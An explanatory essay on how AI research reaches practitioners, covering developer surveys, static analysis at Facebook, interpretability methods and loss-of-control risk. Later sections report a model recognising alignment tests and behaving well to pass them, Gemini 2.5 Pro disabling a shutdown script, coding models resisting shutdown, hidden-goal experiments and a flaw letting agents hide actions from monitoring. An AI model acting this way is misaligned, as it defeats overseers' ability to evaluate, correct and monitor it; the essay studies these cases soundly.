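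In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question whether unused methods are always the result of a failure to put agreed principles into practice. They interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems against human trafficking. All could be expected to care about preventing harm, but they understood harm differently depending on their profession. An investigator wants evidence for a prosecution, whereas a support worker wants to keep a survivor safe. Some features of escort adverts that developers use as signs of trafficking also appear in adverts for consensual sex work, so a tool that finds more victims may also expose more people to surveillance. Someone may therefore understand the tool and still decline to use it. The sample is small and the field unusual, but the argument is a useful warning against assuming that every unused method reflects a lack of training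 or resources.

### Developers who build on other companies' models

Many developers now start from a pre-trained model and adapt it to their product. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 such developers and surveyed another 86. They also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database by type of failure, to see whether developers worry about the failures that occur.

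| Concern | Average importance, out of 5 | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the data used to adapt the model | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 4.55 | 2% |
| Content of the original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Unreliable output | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful or biased output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
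| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The developers gave their highest ratings to problems with data, which account for few incidents in the database, and their lowest to people using the product carelessly or for the wrong purpose. The mismatch is probably smaller than it looks, because the ratings are close together and the database relies mostly on news stories, which rarely trace a failure to its data.

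In the survey, developers rated how often they followed each of eight practices, from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority). Collecting users' feedback about safety scored lowest, at 2.86, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. Users are the people most likely to notice when someone relies on a product for something it can't do. Developers who don't ask them will keep worrying about the data, which they can inspect themselves.

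Eight of the 18 people Gao and colleagues interviewed trusted the companies that supplied their models to have followed safe practices. But in the survey, poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied as the challenges respondents agreed with most. The results are only a rough guide to the profession. The researchers found 13 of the interviewees by contacting 667 people through Hugging Face, and the other five through their own contacts. Nearly half of the survey's respondents had only one or two years' experience with deep learning.

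### Securing machine-learning systems

Practitioners were already relying on their suppliers in this way when Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked 28 organisations how they protected their models from attack. The Microsoft team interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each. Many of the security specialists assumed that popular software for building models, such as TensorFlow, had already been hardened against attacks. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of such attacks. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 out of 28.)

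Organisations also feared different attacks from the ones researchers mostly studied. Ten said the attack that would hurt them most was data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect these organisations remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious after users taught it to post abuse. Only two chose adversarial examples, the attack that had dominated academic work, in which small changes to an input make a model give the wrong answer.

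The team took its proposed remedies from ordinary software security. In January 2002, after a worm exploited an error in its server software, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. This work grew into a standard process that many other companies adopted. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that known vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and its successor, Windows Vista. Other differences between the two systems could explain some of the fall. But the case shows what organisational support can mean in practice, since the developers didn't have to fit security work around other deadlines.

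In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on the one that the non-profit MITRE keeps for ordinary cyberattacks. Microsoft, MITRE and others published a first version later that year, and MITRE now maintains it under the name ATLAS. One analyst in the 2020 interviews had called attacks on machine learning futuristic, but *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) notes that a set of 15 interviews had found evidence of simple attacks on real systems.

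Awareness also appears to have risen. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 87% of developers rated malicious use as very or extremely important, and following security practices was one of their most common habits. However, calling a threat important takes less knowledge than defending against it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 72 participants that attributed practitioners' low awareness of security and privacy threats to companies putting functionality first.

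### Infer: the same warnings at a different time

Facebook's experience with Infer shows how much adoption can depend on when a warning arrives. Infer is a static analyser, a program that checks code for errors without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways the company used it.

At first, Infer checked the entire code of Facebook's Android app every night and produced a list of possible errors. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 of the errors to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms, but the developers fixed almost none of the errors. The team then had Infer comment on each change to the code while other developers were reviewing it.

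| | Nightly list | Comment during code review |
|---|---|---|
| Code examined | The whole Android app | The change a developer had just submitted |
| Errors reported | Old and new | Usually only those the change introduced |
| Recipient | Whoever the team thought could fix it | The author of the change |
| Share fixed | Near zero | Over 70% |

The analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same. The result astonished the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who offered two explanations. A developer who gets a warning about old code has to stop thinking about the current task and recall or learn how that code works, while a developer whose change is under review is already thinking about the right code. A warning during review is also more likely to be relevant to the person who receives it, because the author of a new change is easy to identify and has a reason to care about it,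 while the person who wrote an old error may have left the company.

Engineers also have to fit old warnings in among their other tasks. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that warnings about code already in the main version usually go to an engineer's task list, which can easily contain hundreds of items.

Facebook did not run a randomised experiment, and as the table shows, it changed more than the timing. Errors in the nightly list were in code already in the app, so developers may reasonably have thought them less urgent. A comment in a review is also visible to a colleague who has to approve the change. The difference is much too large to be chance, but nobody can tell how much came from each cause.

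Infer could be used in code reviews only because of how its analysis works. For each procedure (a named block of code that other code can call), it derives a short specification of what the procedure needs beforehand and what it may produce. When another procedure calls that one, Infer uses the specification instead of analysing the called code again. In this way it found an error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where a function could return nothing and the calling code used the result without checking. The missing value originated five procedures deep. Combining specifications also lets Infer check a change without processing the whole app. It is meant to finish in 15 to 20 minutes, whereas a full analysis can take more than an hour, by which time the review may be over.

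Two versions of a bug-finding tool can have the same false alarm rate even if developers fix more of the errors that one of them reports. O'Hearn (2016), who moved from academic research to Facebook and worked on one such tool, Infer, therefore proposed judging them by their fix rate, the share of reported errors that developers fix. The fix rate can be high even if developers fix the easy errors and leave the dangerous ones, so Distefano and colleagues also track serious errors that their tools missed.

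Facebook's security engineers use a searchable list of warnings from a second analyser, Zoncolan, as well as comments during code review, because they sometimes want to find every instance of one flaw in the whole codebase. They tolerate more false alarms, since missing a security hole could be much worse than missing a crash.

### How engineers changed the research

Facebook's engineers also influenced what the Infer researchers worked on. In early 2016 the researchers began developing RacerD, an analysis for data races, which occur when two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. They wanted to prove that code contained no races, and expected to launch the tool in about two years.

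Ten months into the project, engineers on Facebook's Android app heard about it and got in touch. They were about to convert hundreds of components to run in parallel, which could introduce many races, and they couldn't wait another year. They also said that the races in their code would often span several components, so a tool that checked each procedure separately would miss most of them.

The researchers gave up on proving that code was free of races. Instead, they built a faster tool to find races worth fixing, and accepted that it would miss some. The engineers' deadline had also led to a new theoretical question, and the researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, every race reported by a simplified version of the tool is real. According to *RacerD Compositional Static Race Detection*, users value the tool because it is fast, handles large codebases, requires little preparation,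 and gives warnings that developers consider worth acting on.

Infer took a long time to reach this point. Its developers did the underlying university research between 2005 and 2011, founded a company in 2009 and joined Facebook when it bought the company in 2013, according to a case study for REF, Britain's assessment of university research. Much of what they learned about code review was sticky information of the sort von Hippel described, and they acquired it by working at the same company as their users.

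Other AI tools can benefit from better timing. Penda, for instance, moved AI Consult's checks earlier in the visit because the advice had been arriving too late. But this lesson is harder to apply to fairness. Infer's warning points to a line of code that the author can often correct quickly, and nobody at the company wants the error to stay. When a warning says that a model makes more mistakes for one group, there may be no specific line to correct. Fixing the problem could require new data and delay a launch, and the developer who receives the warning may not have the authority to decide on either.

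### What academic researchers are rewarded for

Adapting a method to one group of users takes time, and Rolnick and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers get too little credit for it. They describe four complaints that reviewers at leading conferences make about application-driven papers:

- The paper doesn't use the standard benchmarks. Often this is because those benchmarks measure something else, as when a method for satellite images is tested on photographs of everyday objects.
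- The application is too narrow. Reviewers sometimes say this about entire fields, such as agriculture or healthcare.
- The method is too simple, although a simple method may be exactly what users with modest computers need.
- The method isn't new. One common version is that if it worked so well, somebody would already have done it.

Even finding a suitable reviewer can be difficult, because conferences match papers to reviewers partly by keyword. The keyword "forests", for example, could refer to trees or to the random forest models used to classify them.

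Hiring committees may penalize a candidate for publishing less while spending a year collecting data with a local community. They may also discount work published outside the main machine-learning conferences, even though U-Net, a network design now widely used for medical images, first appeared outside them. Students usually learn methods as a series of improvements on the same benchmark. Their course projects start from data that someone else has cleaned, so they get little practice in turning a user's problem into one that a model can solve.

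This account is plausible, but Rolnick and colleagues do application-driven work themselves and offer no figures on how often reviewers reject it unfairly. Researchers who write other kinds of papers also think that reviewers miss the point.

Conferences also have a good reason to be selective. People read papers from a general machine-learning conference hoping to use the results on their own problems. A paper that applies a known technique to crop maps in one region may be valuable to agronomists, who can also judge it better and are more likely to see it in their own journals. Rolnick and colleagues accept this, and want general conferences to publish application-driven papers only if the papers also offer something to machine learning, such as a method that others can use or a type of task that existing methods handle badly.

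The dispute is therefore mainly about what counts as evidence that a result generalizes. Success on several standard benchmarks is weaker evidence than reviewers often assume, as the disappointing results on WILDS showed. A careful test on one real problem can reveal more about a method than a few more points on familiar datasets, though it can't show by itself that the method works elsewhere. Interpretability researchers similarly disagree about whether their methods must prove useful on practical tasks.

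Conferences have made some room for applied work. By 2024, NeurIPS had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, and AAAI had one for social impact. ICML's 2025 call for papers listed application-driven machine learning as a topic. Separate tracks give authors somewhere to publish, but Rolnick and colleagues hope they will eventually become unnecessary, because they can keep applied work away from researchers who might build on it. Listing a topic does little if reviewers still ask for the usual benchmarks.

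### Why so few safety researchers study people

Finding out whether a method helps its users usually requires studying them. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. In every discipline analysed, researchers wanted to do more of every kind of study with people, from interviews to experiments, than they were doing. They were also more interested in studies in real settings than in laboratory studies.

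Technical researchers valued studies with human subjects less than sociotechnical researchers did, who examine AI together with the people and institutions around it. Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate the usefulness of methods with and without human subjects for four risks. For a serious existing risk, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods with human subjects 0.74 points higher on average. This difference was an estimated 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future risks. A typical technical researcher would therefore rate the two kinds of method almost equally for a serious future risk ($0.74 - 0.32 - 0.33 = 0.09$). That may be reasonable for some of these risks, since there are no affected users to study yet.

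Time and money seem to be the greatest obstacles. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), participants rated lack of time 2.6 on average and lack of funding 2.3. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a roughly $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A third said that field research can take ten times as long and still produce a smaller study. The time and money required help explain why controlled experiments are so rare in the literature on responsible AI.

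Participants rated the effects on their careers and publications at only about 1 out of 4. This seems to contradict Rolnick and colleagues, but the two accounts may be compatible, because a researcher who says there is no time for a two-year field study may mean that they need to publish sooner. Supervisors also create some of the pressure, before a student has a career to damage. One doctoral student described slipping in the questions they cared about while making the thesis look like conventional AI research. Another worried that colleagues in a theoretical group would dismiss studies with people as "woman" research.

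The survey probably overestimates the field's interest in studying people. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through an interdisciplinary conference, and researchers who see no point in such studies were less likely to respond. Most participants were academics in North America or Europe, so the results are weak evidence about researchers at AI companies, who have far better access to users.

Bo and colleagues recommend grants that cover the real cost of studies with human participants, and joint supervision for students whose main adviser has no experience with them. They don't want conferences to require these studies. Researchers without the training or money to do one properly could satisfy the rule with a quick, badly designed study, and readers might then trust a method because people had supposedly tested it.

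## The dispute over usefulness in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to explain how models produce their outputs. Caruana and colleagues built their pneumonia models for doctors to read, but most of the field now studies large networks that nobody designed to be readable. Few people outside the field use its methods, and interpretability researchers disagree about how much this matters.

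### Who could use an explanation?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next word. Some interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations that match recognisable concepts. Others identify which parts of a network perform a particular computation, or build tools that change one behaviour by altering those parts. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists the people who might act on the results.

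| Audience | Possible action | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Choose better training data, remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples, methods for changing behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy models | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts | Check the model's reasoning, change how they work | Explanations in the terms of their own field |
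| End users | Trust an answer or override it | A short rationale in ordinary language |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | Summaries of the whole system |

Developers are probably the easiest to help, because they can inspect the model's internals and often have similar training to the researchers. In one project that Orgad and colleagues cite, roboticists estimated how much each demonstration in their training data helped or harmed a robot's performance. They removed the harmful ones and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

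Interpretability has given auditors more modest help. Stephen Casper and others held a competition in which people used interpretability tools to look for backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model. Participants detected 49% of the backdoors, significantly more than with another family of tools, but that rate is too low to certify that a model has no backdoors.

Radiologists are harder to help than either group because they need to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features of the scan, and many methods can only identify which pixels affected it.

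### What counts as actionable

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight. This test is demanding, because an explanation of what was wrong with a model doesn't count if the developer would have retrained the model anyway.

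They rate work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, and validation is how much evidence they have that it helps. Suppose a team finds the part of a chatbot that makes it invent references. If the team writes only that this "could inform work on reliability", its paper scores low on both. If the team specifies which weights to change and by how much, the paper is concrete. To validate the change, the team would have to make it, count the invented references before and after, and check that the chatbot hasn't become worse at other things.

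Several barriers keep most interpretability research from reaching practical use. Reviewers undervalue applied work, as they do elsewhere in machine learning, and the field has no agreed measure of success. Researchers often study small models and artificial tasks, such as predicting a single word, and compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. Using these methods requires specialist knowledge and usually access to a model's weights, which companies tend to keep secret for the powerful models that safety researchers worry about most.

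Reviewers for a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable. The share in the whole field is probably higher, since these researchers had chosen a workshop on this subject. But a paper counted if even one reviewer flagged it, and reviewers may have had different standards. A 2024 study of citations, by a team that included two of the same authors, is better evidence. It found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas. Few of the citations credit a paper with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models.

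Orgad and colleagues want researchers to keep track of what their insights make possible, though they don't expect every paper to have an immediate use. One of their reasons is that a successful application is evidence that a finding is real. The recent history of the field's most popular tool supports this argument.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading the units one by one reveals little. A common explanation is that the model has more concepts to represent than units to represent them with, so it spreads each concept over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the concepts again. It rewrites the activations $x$ as a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from that list:

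$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The autoencoder learns the weights $W$ and $b$. In the version most relevant here, $\sigma$ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second adds $\lambda$ for every nonzero entry of $z$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, for instance, using one more entry lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.1.

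Researchers call the entries features. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model has about 131,000 of them. To label a feature, researchers give a language model the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and the model generates a description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

This method is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand which concepts to look for. A reliable list of everything a network represents would have helped the pneumonia team, which rejected its neural networks because it had no such list.

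Researchers have no list of the concepts inside a real model to check against, so they often judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the activations with a given number of features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this measure on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

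### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a test of autoencoders that people outside interpretability would care about. They reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make some task easier. The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts phrased so that a model answers something it would normally refuse.

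The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which classifies a prompt using a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the model, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team compared this with probes that used only one or a few autoencoder features. They expected probes limited to a few meaningful features to be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so to classify new kinds of prompt more accurately.

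The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests with jailbreaks attached. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with types of jailbreaks and innocent requests that had not appeared in training.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features together did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

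The autoencoder caused part of the problem by discarding useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones.

The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could score well by using punctuation, much as the pneumonia detectors had used the metal tokens on X-rays. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. They note that this made the test slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

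Simpler methods might have found the flaw too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that they could spot accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well without autoencoders. Autoencoders occasionally did better on individual datasets, but combining them with standard probes did not consistently beat using standard probes alone. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Two of the DeepMind researchers also co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so the two studies are not completely independent.

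Smith and colleagues decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority, but they didn't call autoencoders useless. They acknowledged that autoencoders may be poorly suited to detecting harmful intent, since people disagree about what counts as harmful. The study was still good news for a company that wants to monitor its chatbot, because the cheap method worked.

### AxBench

Interpretability researchers also hope to control models by steering, which means changing the activations while a model runs. To make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, one can take the direction $w$ that represents the bridge and add it to the activations $h$ with some strength $\alpha$:

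$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with simply asking. They took 500 concepts from a public list of autoencoder labels and tested two sizes of Gemma 2, with two and nine billion parameters. For detection, each method had to recognise whether a passage contained the concept. For steering, the model had to respond to ordinary instructions while working the concept in. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

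$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A response that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets zero overall, even though its ordinary average is 1.33. This matters because stronger steering makes models worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues used half the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to measure the result.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
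| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: average activations with the concept minus those without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, came close to it on the smaller model, but prompting improved a great deal on the larger one and did much better than ReFT-r1 there. An interpretability method that is competitive on today's models may therefore not be competitive on later ones. For detection, methods that use activations did slightly better than prompting, and one of the best only requires subtracting one average from another. Product teams may find activations more useful for monitoring models than for controlling them.

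Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor result to the feature labels, which often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better labels. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, through Gemma 2 and matched autoencoder features to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering worked about as well as LoRA on several of the forums, though not as well as prompting.

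This shows that AxBench underestimated what some features can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs of features and tags that matched best, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list. Developers usually have a particular concept in mind, so AxBench is closer to their problem. Choosing features more carefully also helps less as models get bigger, at least in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where the largest model gained least.

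Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow prompts. This is a reasonable defense of a scientific theory, but it doesn't matter to someone choosing a tool. They also describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Steering can still be better than prompting when a prompt would interfere with the measurement. In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers at the company found a direction in the activations that represented the model's awareness of being tested and subtracted it. The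 model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

The researchers gave the auditors a method for a problem they had, and it changed how the auditors interpreted their results. Like the Infer team at Facebook, these researchers worked at the same company as their users. The 8% may not be the true rate, though, because the direction could also have contained something related to misbehaviour. If so, subtracting it may have caused some of what the tests found.

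Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, used this case to argue for a new approach in December 2025. The team had once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now considered that goal too remote and proposed to work backwards from problems that matter for the safety of future AI:

1. Choose a goal that research could plausibly reach, such as finding evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers. The team calls this the North Star.
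2. Choose a proxy task that can be measured on today's models. Success on it should be a good reason to believe that the real goal is closer.
3. Try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.
4. Keep asking how a method could score well on the task without bringing the goal any closer.

The team also accepts research that begins with curiosity. It suggests setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, after which the researchers should try to apply their findings or use them to make a prediction that could turn out wrong.

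An investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the third step. The model was told that the computer it was using to solve maths problems would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They did not need to look at its activations. However, other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

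### How a proxy task differs from a user

A proxy task lets researchers test a method in an afternoon, without recruiting anyone or negotiating access to private data. But the task contains only what the researchers thought to put into it, so it can't reveal that users have asked for the wrong thing. The users von Hippel studied often discovered this once they had tried a prototype.

A product safety team considering the probe for harmful requests would want to know how many of its alarms are false, and it can't tell that from a nearly perfect AUC. As with the sepsis alerts, most alarms can be false when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the probe catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which is compatible with an AUC of 0.999. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, only about 9% of the alarms are correct. The team might still want the probe as a first filter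 before a slower check, but it would have to decide how to treat customers whose harmless requests were flagged. It would also have to deal with attackers who change their methods once they notice that some requests no longer work.

DeepMind's team also distinguishes its programme from applied interpretability, where the goal is to solve a present-day problem. The team mainly wants to learn which methods will work on future models, so a user's disappointment with a method today would be useful evidence but not a decisive objection.

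### Objections to the programme

Proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people aim for it. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when its reasoning includes an explicit plan to lie. The detector could score perfectly on a test made of such cases and still miss more careful deception. The team recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own tasks and replace the ones that no longer track the goal.

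Critics reply that this advice doesn't include a way to recognise when a task has stopped working. They are right, and there may be no general way to do so. A partial safeguard is to keep some tests that nobody has optimised for, as DeepMind's team did with its unfamiliar jailbreaks. Another is to have people use an interpretability method for their own purposes, because they will complain about things that no test measured. Abandoning proxy tasks would not remove the danger, since researchers who improved autoencoders' reconstruction scores were also pursuing a proxy, one less obviously connected to anything people needed. In the same retrospective, Kantamneni and colleagues write that reconstruction may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about.

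Another critic thinks the programme combines the worst of two approaches. Looking inside a model takes a lot of resources, but the programme compares the results with those of methods that need fewer and never look inside. The critic expects the research that performs best in these comparisons to survive, whether or not it taught anyone how models work, and thinks researchers would do better to commit either to understanding models or to improving a measure.

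The team's programme partly meets this objection, because a proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and other groups tried to discover it. A group could succeed only by learning something about the model. However, some may have succeeded largely by searching the training documents, which would not work on a model whose goal nobody had planted. The team also asks for comparisons with simple methods mainly when researchers propose a new method. When researchers claim to understand something, the team accepts a surprising prediction that comes true as sufficient evidence. Reviewers and funders may not respect this distinction, since a higher score is easier to judge than a better explanation.

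The most serious objection is that important discoveries often have no foreseeable use. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. One critic of DeepMind's programme asks people to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world, and then considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years.

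In a smaller example from interpretability, Mor Geva and others showed in 2021 that certain layers of a language model work like a memory in which patterns in the text retrieve associated information. Their work recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used it to develop ways of editing individual facts in a model without retraining it. Geva later co-wrote the paper on actionability, which says that exploratory work like this is imperative.

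DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many. The team argues that the field already has too many, because researchers enjoy this kind of work most, though it admits that this is hard to measure. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle the question, because people remember the curious researchers who succeeded and forget those who spent years on work that led nowhere.

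The Claude audit complicates the case for the programme, even though DeepMind's team presents it as the main example. Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic did the work, finds practical tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. His group usually starts from an interesting question and explores freely. DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgment and works on important problems that few others have studied, so less experienced researchers should not expect the same results. This may be true, but it suggests that the choice of problem matters more than having a score to improve from the first day. The case for testing a finding before building years of research on it is much stronger, and the autoencoder results support it directly.

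Researchers also disagree about which uses count. Some think interpretability should serve only safety, because insights that make models more capable could be dangerous. Orgad and colleagues include better performance among the goals, which gives developers more reason to adopt the methods but also means a successful paper may not improve safety.

### What domain users have gained

Most of these disputes concern people who build or audit AI. There are fewer cases of experts in other fields learning something from a model's internals, and the best known involves chess.

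AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for concepts that people might not know. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI program, which showed that it contained usable information, and if it was novel, which they judged by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones.

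Nobody had words for these concepts, so the researchers turned each one into a set of chess puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters had a fixed amount of time to study examples and part of AlphaZero's search through possible moves. The researchers then tested whether the grandmasters could understand and apply what they had studied.

Orgad and colleagues count this chess research among the work that is both concrete and well validated, and they say the concepts can teach grandmasters. The checks on the concepts are a strength because they don't depend on anyone finding an explanation convincing. The evidence about people is thinner. Results from four players can show that such teaching is possible, but not how well it would work for others, and solving puzzles is easier to measure than winning games. Chess is also a favourable case because a strong program can establish whether a move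 is good, whereas a doctor who learned a new concept from a medical model would have to wait for patients' outcomes to check it.

Evo 2 is an Arc Institute model trained on DNA sequences. The company Goodfire found biologically relevant structure in its activations, which Orgad and colleagues cite as a sign that interpretability could guide scientific research. If a feature matches something biologists already recognise in DNA, this is evidence that the method interprets the model correctly, but biologists haven't learned anything new. They would gain more from a feature that matched nothing they knew, if it led them to an experiment that confirmed what the feature had suggested.

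Orgad and colleagues describe a system that extracts information from medical reports by combining GPT-4 with explicit rules, which let radiologists check how it reached each result. Radiologists could act on this information, but the transparency came from the rules, not from any discovery about what happens inside GPT-4. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that researchers should generally take this approach in high-stakes settings, by using models that people can understand from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

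Even an explanation that makes sense to an expert may not help. Some benchmarks score explanations by how well they match the concepts that doctors or astrophysicists already use. An explanation can score well and still misrepresent what the model did, or it can describe the model accurately in terms no doctor can use. Orgad and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether people make better or faster decisions with the explanation than without it. They cite earlier research in which explanations did not reliably improve people's performance.

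## Safety engineers and research on systems that do not yet exist

So far, the loop has started with someone who used a system and saw it go wrong. But much AI safety research concerns systems that nobody has built, such as an AI that could outwit its supervisors or run a company's research on its own. These systems have no users, so researchers get no complaints about them. They can't safely wait for the first complaint, because the failure might be too large to repair.

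Past accidents are little help in estimating the risks of AI systems that do not yet exist. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, consider an AI company whose staff can no longer halt or reverse what AI systems do to its code in time to prevent serious harm. An analyst would normally split such an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. But researchers have no agreed list of steps, no catastrophe of this kind has happened, and tests of what a model is inclined to do are still immature. Testing today's models more heavily doesn't solve the problem, because even if 300 harmless answers show that a chatbot probably fails less than 1% of the time, that estimate holds only for the same chatbot and the same kinds of question.

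### What today's systems can teach

One position is that developers can learn much of what they need by using each model carefully before they build the next. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model for long tasks that had misbehaved during internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. The company paused its use, turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. This is decent evidence that lessons from one version apply to the next. It also suggests that a developer's employees are the closest thing to users of future systems, since they work with new models first.

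However, a company can learn this way only from failures that somebody notices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. If an agent had exploited it, employees would have had little to report. OpenAI does not rely on observed failures alone, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* recommends acting before risks fully materialise.

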